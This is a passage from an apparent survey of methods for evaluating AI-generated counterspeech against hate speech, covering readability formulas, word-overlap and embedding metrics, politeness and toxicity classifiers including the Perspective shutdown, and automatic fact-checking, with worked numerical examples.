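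Small and fine-tuned models (models given extra training on a particular dataset) are another doubtful case. In *CrowdCounter*, Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models to write counterspeech and still found large differences in GRUEN scores. On their dataset, Flan-T5, a small Google model with 250 million parameters, scored 0.79, while Llama-3, a Meta model 32 times its size, scored 0.64. Asking for a particular strategy usually lowered the score, by as much as 18% for Llama-3 replies meant to shame the author.

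This gap may come more from GRUEN than from the models' fluency, so it may be weaker evidence against the ceiling than it looks. Saha and colleagues ran the Llama models in a compressed form, which they think may have lowered the models' performance, but Llama-3's English is unlikely to be that much worse. GRUEN can take points off for every pair of sentences that overlap. A one-sentence reply has no pairs and a five-sentence reply has ten, so longer replies have more chances to lose points. Saha and colleagues had four experts rate some replies, but they compared those ratings with two other indicators, not with GRUEN. Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN on summaries, dialogue systems and simplified or shortened texts, which are not much like counterspeech.

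Models still produce broken replies. In Cima and colleagues' experiment, about 20% to 41% of the replies from the fine-tuned configurations that people rated were very short, cut off or copied from the toxic message. Even without fine-tuning, the model's replies were cut off more than half the time when its prompt included a summary of the author's past comments. Fluency scores are poor at catching cut-off replies because every word before the cut may be a likely one, which can give the reply an excellent perplexity. Other failures are complete sentences, such as one fine-tuned model's grammatical reply to a pun on the names Obama and Osama: "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'".

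### Readability

Cima and colleagues dropped fluency but kept readability, meaning how easy a text is to read. They measure it with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Reply A has one sentence, seven words and ten syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 7.105 − 120.857, or about 78.9. Most texts score between 0 and 100, and scores in the 70s count as fairly easy to read. Reply B also has seven words but has twelve syllables, because "immigrants" and "benefits" are long words, and it scores only 54.7. A counterspeaker can hardly avoid naming the group under attack, so the score depends partly on whom the hateful message is about.

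The formula takes no account of grammar. "Taxes pay and jobs hold newcomers most" also scores 78.9.

Saha and colleagues measure readability because it is linked to engagement on social media. They use the related Flesch–Kincaid formula, which turns the same two ratios into an American school grade. Human-written replies in their dataset averaged grade 7.6, compared with 8.7 and 8.8 in two older datasets.

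Counterspeech that is easier to read does not seem to be better. Cima and colleagues rescaled Flesch Reading Ease to run from 0 to 1 and treated higher as better. Of their 36 configurations, one of the two that human raters liked best had the lowest score, 0.54. A fine-tuned configuration that raters placed well below the unmodified model scored 0.89. Its replies averaged 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 74 for the favourite, and short sentences raise the score whatever they contain.

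### Fluent and still recognisably machine-made

A 4 on the rubric in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models* requires text indistinguishable from good human writing. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song and colleagues tested whether people and classifiers could tell the difference. They collected 29,181 human replies to hateful posts, about half from ordinary Reddit users and half from paid crowd workers. They then generated 54,136 replies with Llama 2 in four ways:

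- Prompt: ask the model for a reply.
- Prompt and select: ask for several replies and let classifiers choose the most diverse and relevant.
- Fine-tune: train the model on existing pairs of hateful posts and replies.
- Constrained: train the model with rewards, as Hong and colleagues did.

BERT classifiers were trained to distinguish human replies from machine-generated ones. Two research assistants did the same by eye on 100 replies from each source. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing.

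| Method | Classifier | Research assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Prompt and select | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Constrained | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tune | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Fluency therefore did not make the replies pass for human, except in the fine-tuned case, where the assistants were close to guessing. They agreed with each other on 94% of that sample (kappa 0.88), so they mostly made the same mistakes. Some human replies misled them because the paid workers who wrote them had used stock phrases such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable".

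Several features distinguished the machine replies from those written by people. The machine replies contained more words expressing certainty and fewer negative and hateful words. All but the fine-tuned ones also contained more positive words. The prompted replies tended to be long and used stock phrases such as "It's understandable that". Some machine replies objected to a single word and missed the point of the post. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how specifically a reply answered the post, the constrained replies had a median of 1.5 and the crowd workers' replies 2.5. Reddit users' replies often scored 4 or 5.

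The classifier's near-perfect scores warrant some caution because it may have relied on length or a few favourite phrases, which a better prompt could change. Song and colleagues tested one family of models on one platform and say that newer models may do better.

Later work casts doubt on the assumption that sounding human is an advantage. Cima and colleagues asked crowd workers how far they agreed that AI had generated each reply. The fine-tuned replies seemed more human but less relevant, adequate, truthful and persuasive. Raters preferred the unmodified model's formulaic replies, although these seemed the most artificial. Cima and colleagues think raters liked these replies because they recognised the style of a moderator. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another about artificiality (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.002), perhaps because every reply they saw came from a machine.

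Song and colleagues also see a danger in replies that pass for human, because the same ability could be used to manipulate people. A platform might reasonably prefer a bot that writes well but is clearly identifiable as one.

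## Word-overlap scores for relevance and diversity

Relevance and diversity both depend on how similar texts are. A relevant reply should have something in common with the message it answers, and the replies in a diverse set should have little in common with one another. Counterspeech researchers measure both with scores borrowed from other fields: BLEU from machine translation, ROUGE from summarisation, and BERTScore from translation and image captioning. In those fields, a program compares a machine's text with a human-written one that already has the right content. Most problems with using these scores for counterspeech arise because there is often no such text.

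### How the scores compare two texts

ROUGE and BLEU count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Pay" is a 1-gram and "pay taxes" is a 2-gram. Precision is the share of the machine text's n-grams that also occur in the human text, and recall is the share of the human text's n-grams that also occur in the machine text. Ganesan, in *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summaries?*, compares the machine summary "the cat was found under the bed" with the human summary "the cat was under the bed". They have six words in common. Recall is 6/6, because no word of the human summary is missing, and precision is 6/7, because "found" is extra. The F1 score combines the two:

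F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it is 12/13, or about 0.92.

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin (2004), who introduced ROUGE, compares the human sentence "police killed the gunman" with two machine versions, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The two versions get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first a higher recall, 3/4 against 2/4. Even with ROUGE-L, a text that leaves out "not" loses only one matching word.

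BLEU starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, give the absurd translation "the the the the the the the", whose plain precision is 7/7 if the human translation is "the cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore counts a word no more often than it occurs in any one human translation, which cuts the precision to 2/7. It does the same for pairs, triples and runs of four words, and combines the four precisions p₁ to p₄:

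BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes brevity, because a two-word translation such as "of the" could have perfect precision. It is 1 if the machine's texts are longer in total than the human ones, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the total lengths of the human and machine texts. Because the precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole score zero. A zero is rare over hundreds of sentences but common for one short reply, so smoothed versions exist for single sentences.

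Both scores miss synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "people like foreign cars". "People like visiting places abroad" shares two words with it and "consumers prefer imported cars" shares only one, so BLEU gives a higher score to the sentence with the wrong meaning. BERTScore doesn't need exact matches because it uses a language model such as BERT to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then measures how similar each word in one text is to each word in the other, using the cosine of the angle between their lists, and pairs each word with its closest match. Precision is the average similarity of these matches for the machine's words, and recall is the average for the human's words.

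Suppose the human text is "immigrants work" and the machine's is "newcomers hold jobs". ROUGE-1 is 0. With invented similarities, "newcomers" might match "immigrants" at 0.9, "jobs" might match "work" at 0.8, and "hold" might match "work" at 0.6. Recall is then (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, precision is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.77, and F1 is about 0.81. Zhang and colleagues offer a version that gives rare words more weight. They tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, where a good machine text means the same as the human one, and it matched human judgements more closely than the older scores did.

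### Comparing a reply with a reference reply

A reply to M ("immigrants never work and only take benefits") can be compared with M itself or with a reference reply, a human-written answer to M. The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 scores of the three replies against M and against two possible references, one factual and one a joke.

| Reply | Against M | Against "most immigrants work and pay taxes" | Against "my surgeon will be surprised to hear it" |
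|---|---|---|---|
| A: "most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes" | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B: "true, immigrants never work and take benefits" | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0 |
| C: "please be kind to everyone" | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

With the factual reference, A scores highest, as it should, although B is close behind because it shares "immigrants", "work" and "and". With the joke as the reference, A scores 0 and C scores highest because it shares "be" and "to". The ranking changes only because the reference does, yet both references are reasonable answers to M, and a dataset might contain either.

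Real references differ just as much. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) quotes two replies from CONAN to the claim that Muslims have nothing useful to add to "our culture". One lists money, expertise and tasty food. In the other, the writer credits a Muslim with their surgery and the care that followed. The replies share only the words "the", "to" and "I", so their ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.12. If one were a model's output and the other its reference, the low score would make the model seem to have failed.

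Word-overlap scores work better with more references. CONAN has an average of 12.7 replies per hateful message, but its successor MT-CONAN, which covers more target groups, has only 1.35, so most of its messages have a single reference. Adding references also raises the score without any change in quality. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Scores from datasets with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable.

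Papineni and colleagues argue that one reference per text can be enough if the test is large and the references come from several translators with different styles. They accept that BLEU often misjudges individual sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if all the references read "economy of East Asia". But every system is scored against the same references, so these errors should cancel out over the whole test. When they kept only one randomly chosen reference for each text, their five systems stayed in the same order.

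This defence is weaker for counterspeech. Translators of the same sentence choose different words for the same content, but counterspeakers choose different content, and systems differ in which content they favour. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, labelled the strategies in 853 human replies and in language models' replies to offensive Twitter comments on news articles. A positive tone made up 12.9% of the strategies in the human replies and 20.2% in the models', while hostile language made up 16.0% in the human replies and 6.9% in the models'. A polite model will consistently differ from such references, and testing on more examples doesn't remove that difference.

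Lin and colleagues also told models which strategy to use. On GLEU, a relative of BLEU, GPT-3.5 scored 0.029 when asked for hostile language, its best result for any strategy, and 0.013 when asked for a positive tone. Its hostile replies, the kind counterspeech guides advise against, therefore overlapped most with the human ones. But both scores are very low, and the two strategies score almost the same on BERTScore (0.834 for hostile language and 0.836 for a positive tone).

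Scores are usually very low in this kind of comparison. When Saha and colleagues tested four models on three datasets, every GLEU score fell between 0.01 and 0.03, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a bad one. They added a classifier that detects whether a text is counterspeech, partly because a single reference "might not be the only way to counter" a message.

BERTScore has the opposite problem, because its scores bunch together near the top. Without special instructions, the four models that Lin and colleagues tested got GLEU scores of 0.004 to 0.011 but BERTScores of 0.80 to 0.83. A reader could conclude from the first that the replies were nothing like the human ones and from the second that they were close. Zhang and colleagues noticed that BERTScore uses only a narrow part of its scale and suggested a correction. They compute the average score b of a million random pairs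 of sentences, which have almost nothing to do with each other, and rescale:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

If b were 0.80, a score of 0.83 would become 0.15. The correction makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change how systems rank, so it can't make up for a poorly chosen reference.

### Comparing a reply with the hateful message

Zubiaga and colleagues point out that none of these reference-based scores uses the hateful message. A reply could match its reference well and still miss something in the message. Cima and colleagues had no references for their Reddit comments, so they scored relevance by computing ROUGE between the reply and the toxic message.

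The first column of the table gives the scores against M. A and M have seven words each and share only "and", so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/7. B shares six of its seven words with M and scores 0.86. C scores 0, which is appropriate, but B, which endorses the hate, scores six times as high as A, which rebuts it. BLEU is no better, giving B about 0.49 and both A and C 0. A gets 0 because it shares no pair of consecutive words with M.

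B is relevant, so its high score would do no harm if a separate check for adequacy removed it. The low scores of good replies are a bigger problem. The joke about the surgeon clearly answers M, but it shares no words with M and scores 0, the same as C. Even among replies that oppose M, overlap mostly measures whether the writer repeated M's words, which is the negative style of rebuttal that some philosophers warn against. For example, "It is false that immigrants never work" would score much higher than A.

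A reply that repeated M unchanged would get a perfect relevance score of 1. Cima and colleagues treat copying eight or more words in a row from the toxic message as a failure, yet such copying raises the score.

A longer reply can also score lower without being less relevant. If B continued with fourteen more words, none of them in M, its precision would fall to 6/21 and its F1 to 0.43. Length may have lowered the relevance score of Cima and colleagues' unmodified model, whose replies averaged 56 tokens and scored 0.12. A version they fine-tuned on counterspeech and Reddit conversations averaged 19 tokens and scored 0.18.

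That fine-tuned version also shows that a higher score can mean little. About 13% of its replies were themselves toxic, and about 80% had none of the usual marks of a moderator stepping in, such as an instruction to the author, an appeal to a norm or an opening command. The missing marks are a less serious problem than the toxicity, since A has none of them either and is a good reply, but the model was supposed to be acting as a moderator.

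All 36 of Cima and colleagues' configurations scored between 0.08 and 0.21 for relevance. A would fall in the middle of that range, and B would score about four times as high as the best configuration. A configuration's replies might score near the bottom because they are generic or because they are specific but use different words, and someone has to read them to tell which.

### Measuring diversity

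For diversity, Cima and colleagues compare a system's replies with one another. For n replies r₁ to rₙ, the score is

Diversity = 1 − (1 / (n(n − 1))) × the sum of ROUGE(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so dividing by n(n − 1) gives the average similarity. Diversity is 1 minus this average, so identical replies score 0 and replies with no words in common score 1. Among A, B and C, only A and B have a word in common ("and"), which gives them a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1/7. The other two pairs score 0. The average is (1/7 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.05, so diversity is about 0.95. That is higher than the 0.88 reached by the best of Cima and colleagues' 36 systems, although B endorses the hate. Removing B would raise the score to 1, and replacing B with a good reply, "most newcomers work and pay taxes", would lower it.

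An average diversity score also doesn't show how a system repeats itself. Suppose a system answers 128 messages by alternating between two fixed replies with no words in common. Each reply is identical to 63 of the other 127, so diversity is 1 − 63/127, or about 0.50. Cima and colleagues' unmodified model, which wrote a new reply to each of 128 comments, scored 0.56. About 90% of the replies from their configurations without fine-tuning contained at least one stock moderation phrase.

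Other researchers use different diversity scores:

- Distinct bigrams (dist-2) is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. A, B and C contain 16 pairs, all different, so they score 1. C posted ten times contains 40 pairs, only 4 of them different, and scores 0.1.
- Bigram entropy (ent-2) measures how unpredictable the word pairs are. It adds up −p × log₂ p over the different pairs, where p is each pair's share of the total. Sixteen equally common pairs give 4 bits, and the four pairs of the repeated C give 2 bits.
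- Repetition rate is based on the n-grams that occur more than once in a system's output. Lower is better.
- Novelty measures how far a system's replies differ from its training data. Zubiaga and colleagues compute it from the n-grams in the replies that also occur in that data.
- Embedding diversity replaces ROUGE in Cima and colleagues' formula with the cosine similarity of whole replies, each turned into a list of numbers as BERTScore does with words. "Newcomers hold jobs" and "immigrants work" would count as nearly the same reply.

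These scores can disagree, partly because some of them depend on the amount of text. A longer sample repeats common word pairs such as "of the" more often, which lowers dist-2, but it also contains more different pairs, which raises ent-2. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five human replies as examples and told it which strategy to use, its dist-2 rose from 0.57 to 0.73 and its embedding diversity from 0.66 to 0.79, but its ent-2 fell from 10.4 to 8.2. The most likely reason is that it copied the short length of the human replies. In the same study, Llama-3 without examples had the highest ent-2 of the four models and by far the lowest dist-2. Lin and colleagues did not take its high ent-2 as a sign of diversity and suspected unpredictable phrasing instead.

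Novelty differs from diversity because a model can produce varied replies by copying many training examples, or repeat one reply that appears in none of them. On Saha and colleagues' own dataset, Flan-T5 had the highest embedding diversity (0.85) and the lowest novelty (0.62), while Llama-3 had the lowest diversity (0.78) and the highest novelty (0.80). The four models ranked in opposite orders on the two scores. Zubiaga and colleagues note that novelty means little for a model with no counterspeech training, because it has no training replies to copy.

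Human replies usually score higher on diversity than model replies. In Lin and colleagues' data, human replies had an embedding diversity of 0.90, against 0.58 to 0.66 for the models without special instructions. The models' replies were nearly interchangeable. For example, one acknowledged that the author was upset and asked for a respectful conversation, and another reminded its reader that everyone deserves respect. The comparison slightly favors people, though, because many Twitter users wrote the human replies, while each model answered all 853 comments. One person answering that many comments would probably repeat themselves too.

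The way people collect replies also affects the score. Saha and colleagues asked different crowd workers for different types of reply to the same message, and their website rejected any reply almost identical to one already submitted more than ten times. Their dataset scored 0.85 for embedding diversity, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 for two older datasets. These collection methods are sensible, but the score partly reflects the website's rules.

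Efforts to raise diversity can make replies worse. The examples and strategies that made GPT-3.5's replies more diverse also lowered a classifier's average confidence that they were counterspeech from 0.87 to 0.53, and raised their toxicity score from 0.06 to 0.08. Some of the drop in confidence may be classifier error, since a classifier could easily miss a joke or a sarcastic question. But the strategies included hostile language, and a system that imitates the whole range of human replies will imitate that too.

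### Whether the choice of score matters

Since all three similarity scores have weaknesses, Cima and colleagues checked whether their results depended on ROUGE by recomputing four indicators with BLEU and with BERTScore. The indicators were relevance, diversity, adaptation (1 minus the ROUGE between a configuration's replies and those of the unmodified model) and a form of personalisation (the ROUGE between a reply and the author's earlier comments).

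Cima and colleagues got much the same results for diversity, adaptation and personalisation whichever score they used. For relevance, ROUGE and BLEU gave very similar results, but BERTScore was largely uncorrelated with either. They describe the overall result as "relatively strong invariance", which is fair for the other three indicators but not for relevance. A researcher who switched from ROUGE to BERTScore would get a substantially different ranking of systems for relevance.

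They do not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that repetition is easier to detect than relevance. A system that keeps using stock phrases repeats both its words and its meaning, so any of the three scores will detect the repetition. A reply and the message it answers usually share few words, so ROUGE and BLEU depend on a handful of matches, many of them words like "and". BERTScore also counts related words, which ought to help A, where "newcomers" and "jobs" are close to "immigrants" and "work". It does not solve the problem with B, however, because BERTScore was designed to give high scores to texts that mean the same, and the reply closest in meaning to M is one that agrees with it.

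Which scores agree also depends on which texts they compare. Zubiaga and colleagues compared replies with references and ranked nine sets of replies, eight from models and one written by people. ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave similar rankings (Spearman correlation 0.88), while ROUGE-L and BLEU barely agreed (0.3), although both count overlapping words. In Cima and colleagues' check of relevance, ROUGE agreed with BLEU instead. Neither pattern may be general, because Zubiaga and colleagues ranked only nine sets and the two studies used different versions and settings. But a researcher can't assume that two overlap scores are interchangeable because they agreed in another study. None of the three scores closely matched human preferences in Zubiaga and colleagues' ranking.

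## Classifiers and fact checks for politeness and truthfulness

Researchers mostly measure politeness with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. They measure truthfulness by comparing a reply with evidence. Word overlap can't show whether a reply is polite or truthful.

### How a classifier scores a text

Many classifiers start from a language model such as BERT, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability:

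p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. During training, the program processes thousands of texts that people have labelled, for example as toxic or not toxic, and sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to bring its probabilities closer to the labels. A classifier with several categories, such as eight levels of politeness, computes one total per category and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

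A toy classifier that weighs each word separately shows how such scores can mislead. Suppose "stupid" and "immigrants" both appeared often in the toxic training texts, so "stupid" has a weight of 4 and "immigrants" a weight of 0.5. Every other word has a weight of 0, and the constant is −3.

| Text | z | Probability that it is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "stupid immigrants never work" | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "calling immigrants stupid is wrong" | 1.5 | 0.82 |
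| "how brave of you to type that" | −3 | 0.05 |
| "let me explain this slowly for you" | −3 | 0.05 |

The toy classifier doesn't distinguish the insult from the objection to it. It gives sarcasm and condescension excellent scores because they contain no bad words. Real classifiers use the context of words and still make these mistakes, though less often.

### Politeness classifiers

Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *CounterGeDi*, built a system that steers replies towards politeness while writing them. A model called DialoGPT proposes the next word, and a second model estimates how likely the text is to be polite if that word comes next. The system combines the two:

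chance of a word ∝ P(word) × P(polite, given the word)^ω

The exponent ω sets how much politeness counts. Suppose that after "you are", DialoGPT gives "wrong" a probability of 0.30 and "mistaken" 0.10, and the politeness model gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With ω = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.09, so "mistaken" becomes more likely than "wrong".

To test whether this worked, Saha and colleagues scored the finished replies with a separate BERT classifier, which rates politeness from 0 to 7, and with a toxicity classifier. They also had people rate the politeness of a small sample. The table gives the results for hateful Reddit posts. GPS is the three-step system from *Generate, Prune, Select*.

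| System | Probability of being non-toxic | Politeness, classifier (0 to 7) | Politeness, people (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| DialoGPT | 0.82 | 5.24 | 2.66 |
| DialoGPT steered towards politeness | – | 6.05 | 3.50 |

GPS and DialoGPT are equally non-toxic, but the classifier rates DialoGPT as far more polite. Human raters ranked the three systems in the same order as the classifier, here and on two other datasets, but the gap they saw between GPS and DialoGPT was only about a sixth of their scale, compared with about half of the classifier's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human sample was only 20 sets of replies per dataset, but low toxicity doesn't imply politeness on either scale.

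Scores from different politeness classifiers are not comparable, even on the same scale. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, the average of 2.37 for Llama 2's replies also came from a BERT classifier that scores from 0 to 7, with an F1 score of 0.91. This doesn't show that DialoGPT, an older and much smaller model, is twice as polite as Llama 2, because the replies in the two studies answered different posts and the classifiers were trained separately.

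A poor reply can also score high on politeness. In Song and colleagues' study, the replies from the model trained with rewards were the least specific but also the most polite, often because they apologised and encouraged the post's author to be respectful. Saha and colleagues also steered replies towards emotions. One reply steered towards joy, answering a post that contained a slur against disabled people, was cheerful and friendly but useless. It included "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather".

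### Toxicity scores and the end of Perspective

Cima and colleagues used Perspective as a stand-in for a politeness score. Perspective is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A program sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for each of five related attributes, such as insult and threat. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

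Jigsaw scaled the score on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so it overstates the probability that a text is toxic where toxic texts are rarer. If only 1 reply in 20 is toxic, a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, would mean odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, even if the scores were perfectly accurate for the balanced collection. Researchers also choose different cut-offs. Cima and colleagues counted comments as toxic from 0.5 upwards when they selected the messages for their models to answer, while others use 0.7.

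Perspective scores a text without the message it answers and reads only the first 501 characters. This is a particular problem for counterspeech, which often quotes an insult and usually has to name the group under attack. Hartmann and colleagues list studies in which Perspective labelled counterspeech as hateful, flagged slurs that members of a group use about themselves, and missed hate that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Scores also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word got 0.10, while the same insult in English got 0.97.

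A researcher who picks the system with the lowest toxicity may therefore pick one whose replies never mention immigrants, such as reply C ("please be kind to everyone"). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions to the people labelling the training data accepted either condition alone. By that standard, a courteous warning that makes someone who posted a hateful message leave could count as toxic.

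Scores from different years are not comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A new system could therefore look less toxic than an old one just because someone scored it later.

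Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will shut down on 31 December. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers users no direct help with moving to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat Cima and colleagues' toxicity measurements or score a new system in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but only on those texts.

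There is no single successor. The main candidates are:

- Detoxify, a free classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. It covers seven languages, against Perspective's eighteen, and its documentation warns that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service, which is free and sorts texts into thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name, so the comparability problem would remain.
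- Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google, which anyone can download. The user writes the definition of harmful content into the prompt.
- General language models. On the support forum of Discourse, a company that makes forum software, a user who asked whether to switch to them got the answer yes.

Models that take a written definition seem best suited to counterspeech, because researchers can specify in the prompt that quoting a slur to object to it is not toxic. But researchers who use different prompts measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues advise using downloadable models with fixed versions and human labels where possible. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its competitors may be no better.

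### When an imperfect classifier is good enough

A classifier that makes mistakes may still be useful, and Zheng and colleagues tested this for counterspeech. They took 2,728 pairs of hateful messages and replies, and five native English speakers labelled each reply for five attributes. Four are strategies: stating facts, denouncing the message (which includes warning of consequences), showing empathy and pointing out hypocrisy. The fifth is stance, which is whether the reply is positive, neutral or antagonistic towards the author.

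The five annotators divided 2,628 pairs among themselves and all labelled the remaining 100. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier for each attribute using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and compared its predictions on those 100 pairs with the majority label. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores, which gives rare and common categories equal weight.

They then had six language models write 1,000 replies each for every attribute. For the strategies, half the prompts asked for the attribute and half did not. The classifiers ranked the models by how well the replies followed the prompts, and so did two experts, after labelling 100 replies per model and attribute. The last column of the table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings.

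| Attribute | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Classifier, macro-F1 | Average annotator, macro-F1 | Tau between classifier and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Denouncing | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Empathy | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.81 | not significant |
| Hypocrisy | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Stance | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | not significant |

The hypocrisy classifier was the worst at labelling single replies but ranked the models almost exactly as the experts did. The empathy classifier labelled replies as well as the average annotator, but its ranking was unreliable.

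This is possible because a ranking depends on how the mistakes are spread across the systems. Suppose two systems write 100 replies each, and 80 of the first system's replies and 60 of the second's denounce the hate. A classifier that misses 30% of these replies from each system counts 56 and 42, so it ranks the systems correctly despite mislabelling 42 of the 200 replies. Now suppose the systems write 80 and 75 empathetic replies, and a better classifier misses only ten, all of them indirect ones from the first system. It mislabels just 5% of the replies but counts 70 and 75, which reverses the order.

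Zheng and colleagues suggest that the empathy classifier has trouble because empathy overlaps more with other strategies, though they did not test this explanation. In their data, 39% of the empathetic replies also stated facts, compared with 25% of the replies that pointed out hypocrisy.

Six models are very few for comparing rankings. They form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.87, or (14 − 1) / 15, means that the classifier swapped one pair. Two swapped pairs would give 0.73, which is no longer significant in an exact test (p = 0.056). A non-significant result can therefore come from a ranking that is nearly right or from one that is useless. For empathy and stance, the confidence intervals included 0, so those rankings may be useless. The models were also fairly old, among them Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-V3.

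Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each annotator's labels. For empathy and stance, some of these passed the ranking test that the classifier trained on everyone's labels had failed, so the team used one annotator's classifier for each of those attributes to compare 15 models. This is reasonable but risky, because with five more classifiers to try, one may pass by luck. Disagreement between annotators affected the rankings less than one might expect. Two annotators hardly agreed on which replies pointed out hypocrisy (kappa 0.11), but the classifiers trained on their labels ranked the 15 models similarly (0.68 on a version of tau that gives the top places more weight).

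Stance is the attribute closest to politeness, because the annotators' guidelines define a positive stance as empathic, kind, polite or civil, and its classifier was one of the two that failed the ranking test. A researcher who uses a politeness classifier to compare systems should therefore first check its ranking against a human one. Zheng and colleagues found that 75 to 90 labelled replies per model gave fairly stable results, which is a manageable number to label. A platform that wants to block rude replies before posting them needs a classifier that is right about each reply, and a good ranking is not evidence of that.

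### Why truthfulness needs checking

The "factual" label in Zheng and colleagues' data means that a reply presents factual claims, not that the claims are true, so a reply with an invented statistic can also get the label. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2021) gives an example from GPT-2. In reply to the claim that Muslims were invading the country, the model put the number of Muslims in the United Kingdom at 16,938,000, when the official figure was just above 3 million. The sentence was fluent, but the inflated number supported the claim it was meant to counter.

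Newer models know far more, but they still state wrong facts, so their truthfulness can't be assumed the way their fluency often is. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, models that reason step by step before answering make substantially more false statements in long answers than models that don't.

### The steps of a fact check

An automatic fact check finds the claims in a reply, searches for evidence about each one, and tests whether the evidence supports it. Each step can go wrong with Reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes").

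A makes two claims, that most newcomers hold jobs and that most newcomers pay taxes, but neither is precise enough to check. "Newcomers" could mean everyone born abroad or only last year's refugees. "Hold jobs" could refer to all adults or only to those of working age. "Pay taxes" could include sales tax, which almost everyone pays, or mean only income tax, which not everyone pays. A also doesn't specify a country or year, so a program has to infer them from the thread or assume them.

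Many replies, such as questions, contain no claim to check. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a system that searches the web only when it detects a factual claim. This avoids unnecessary searches, but any claim the system fails to detect goes unchecked. Personal statements are harder to check because a web search won't show whether they are true of the writer. For example, "My surgeon will be surprised to hear it" and "money is tight for me too" can be true when a person writes them, but not when a bot does.

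Searching for evidence with words from a hateful message can return text that accepts the message's premise. When Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini searched news articles and Wikipedia for material to answer "Islam is a disease", words from the message itself led to sentences such as "Do Muslims want to heal from the disease?" Words from a human-written reply led to sentences about Islam and tolerance instead. A system writing a new reply has no human-written one to draw on, so the researchers trained a model to predict the words that such a reply would contain.

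The last step is usually to test entailment, which means checking whether someone who accepts the evidence would have to accept the claim. The evidence can support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. Suppose one source reports that 68% of working-age immigrants in a country had jobs in 2025, and another reports 35% for refugees who arrived in the previous two years. The first supports A and the second contradicts it, and both may be correct. A more specific reply, such as "68% of working-age immigrants here had a job in 2025", solves this. It is duller than A, but a sceptic can look it up.

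In some newer systems, a language model searches, reads, reasons about what is missing and searches again. He, Qian and colleagues note in *Veri-R1* that most such systems rely on prompts or fixed procedures. They instead use rewards to train a model to search and reason.

### Writing replies from evidence

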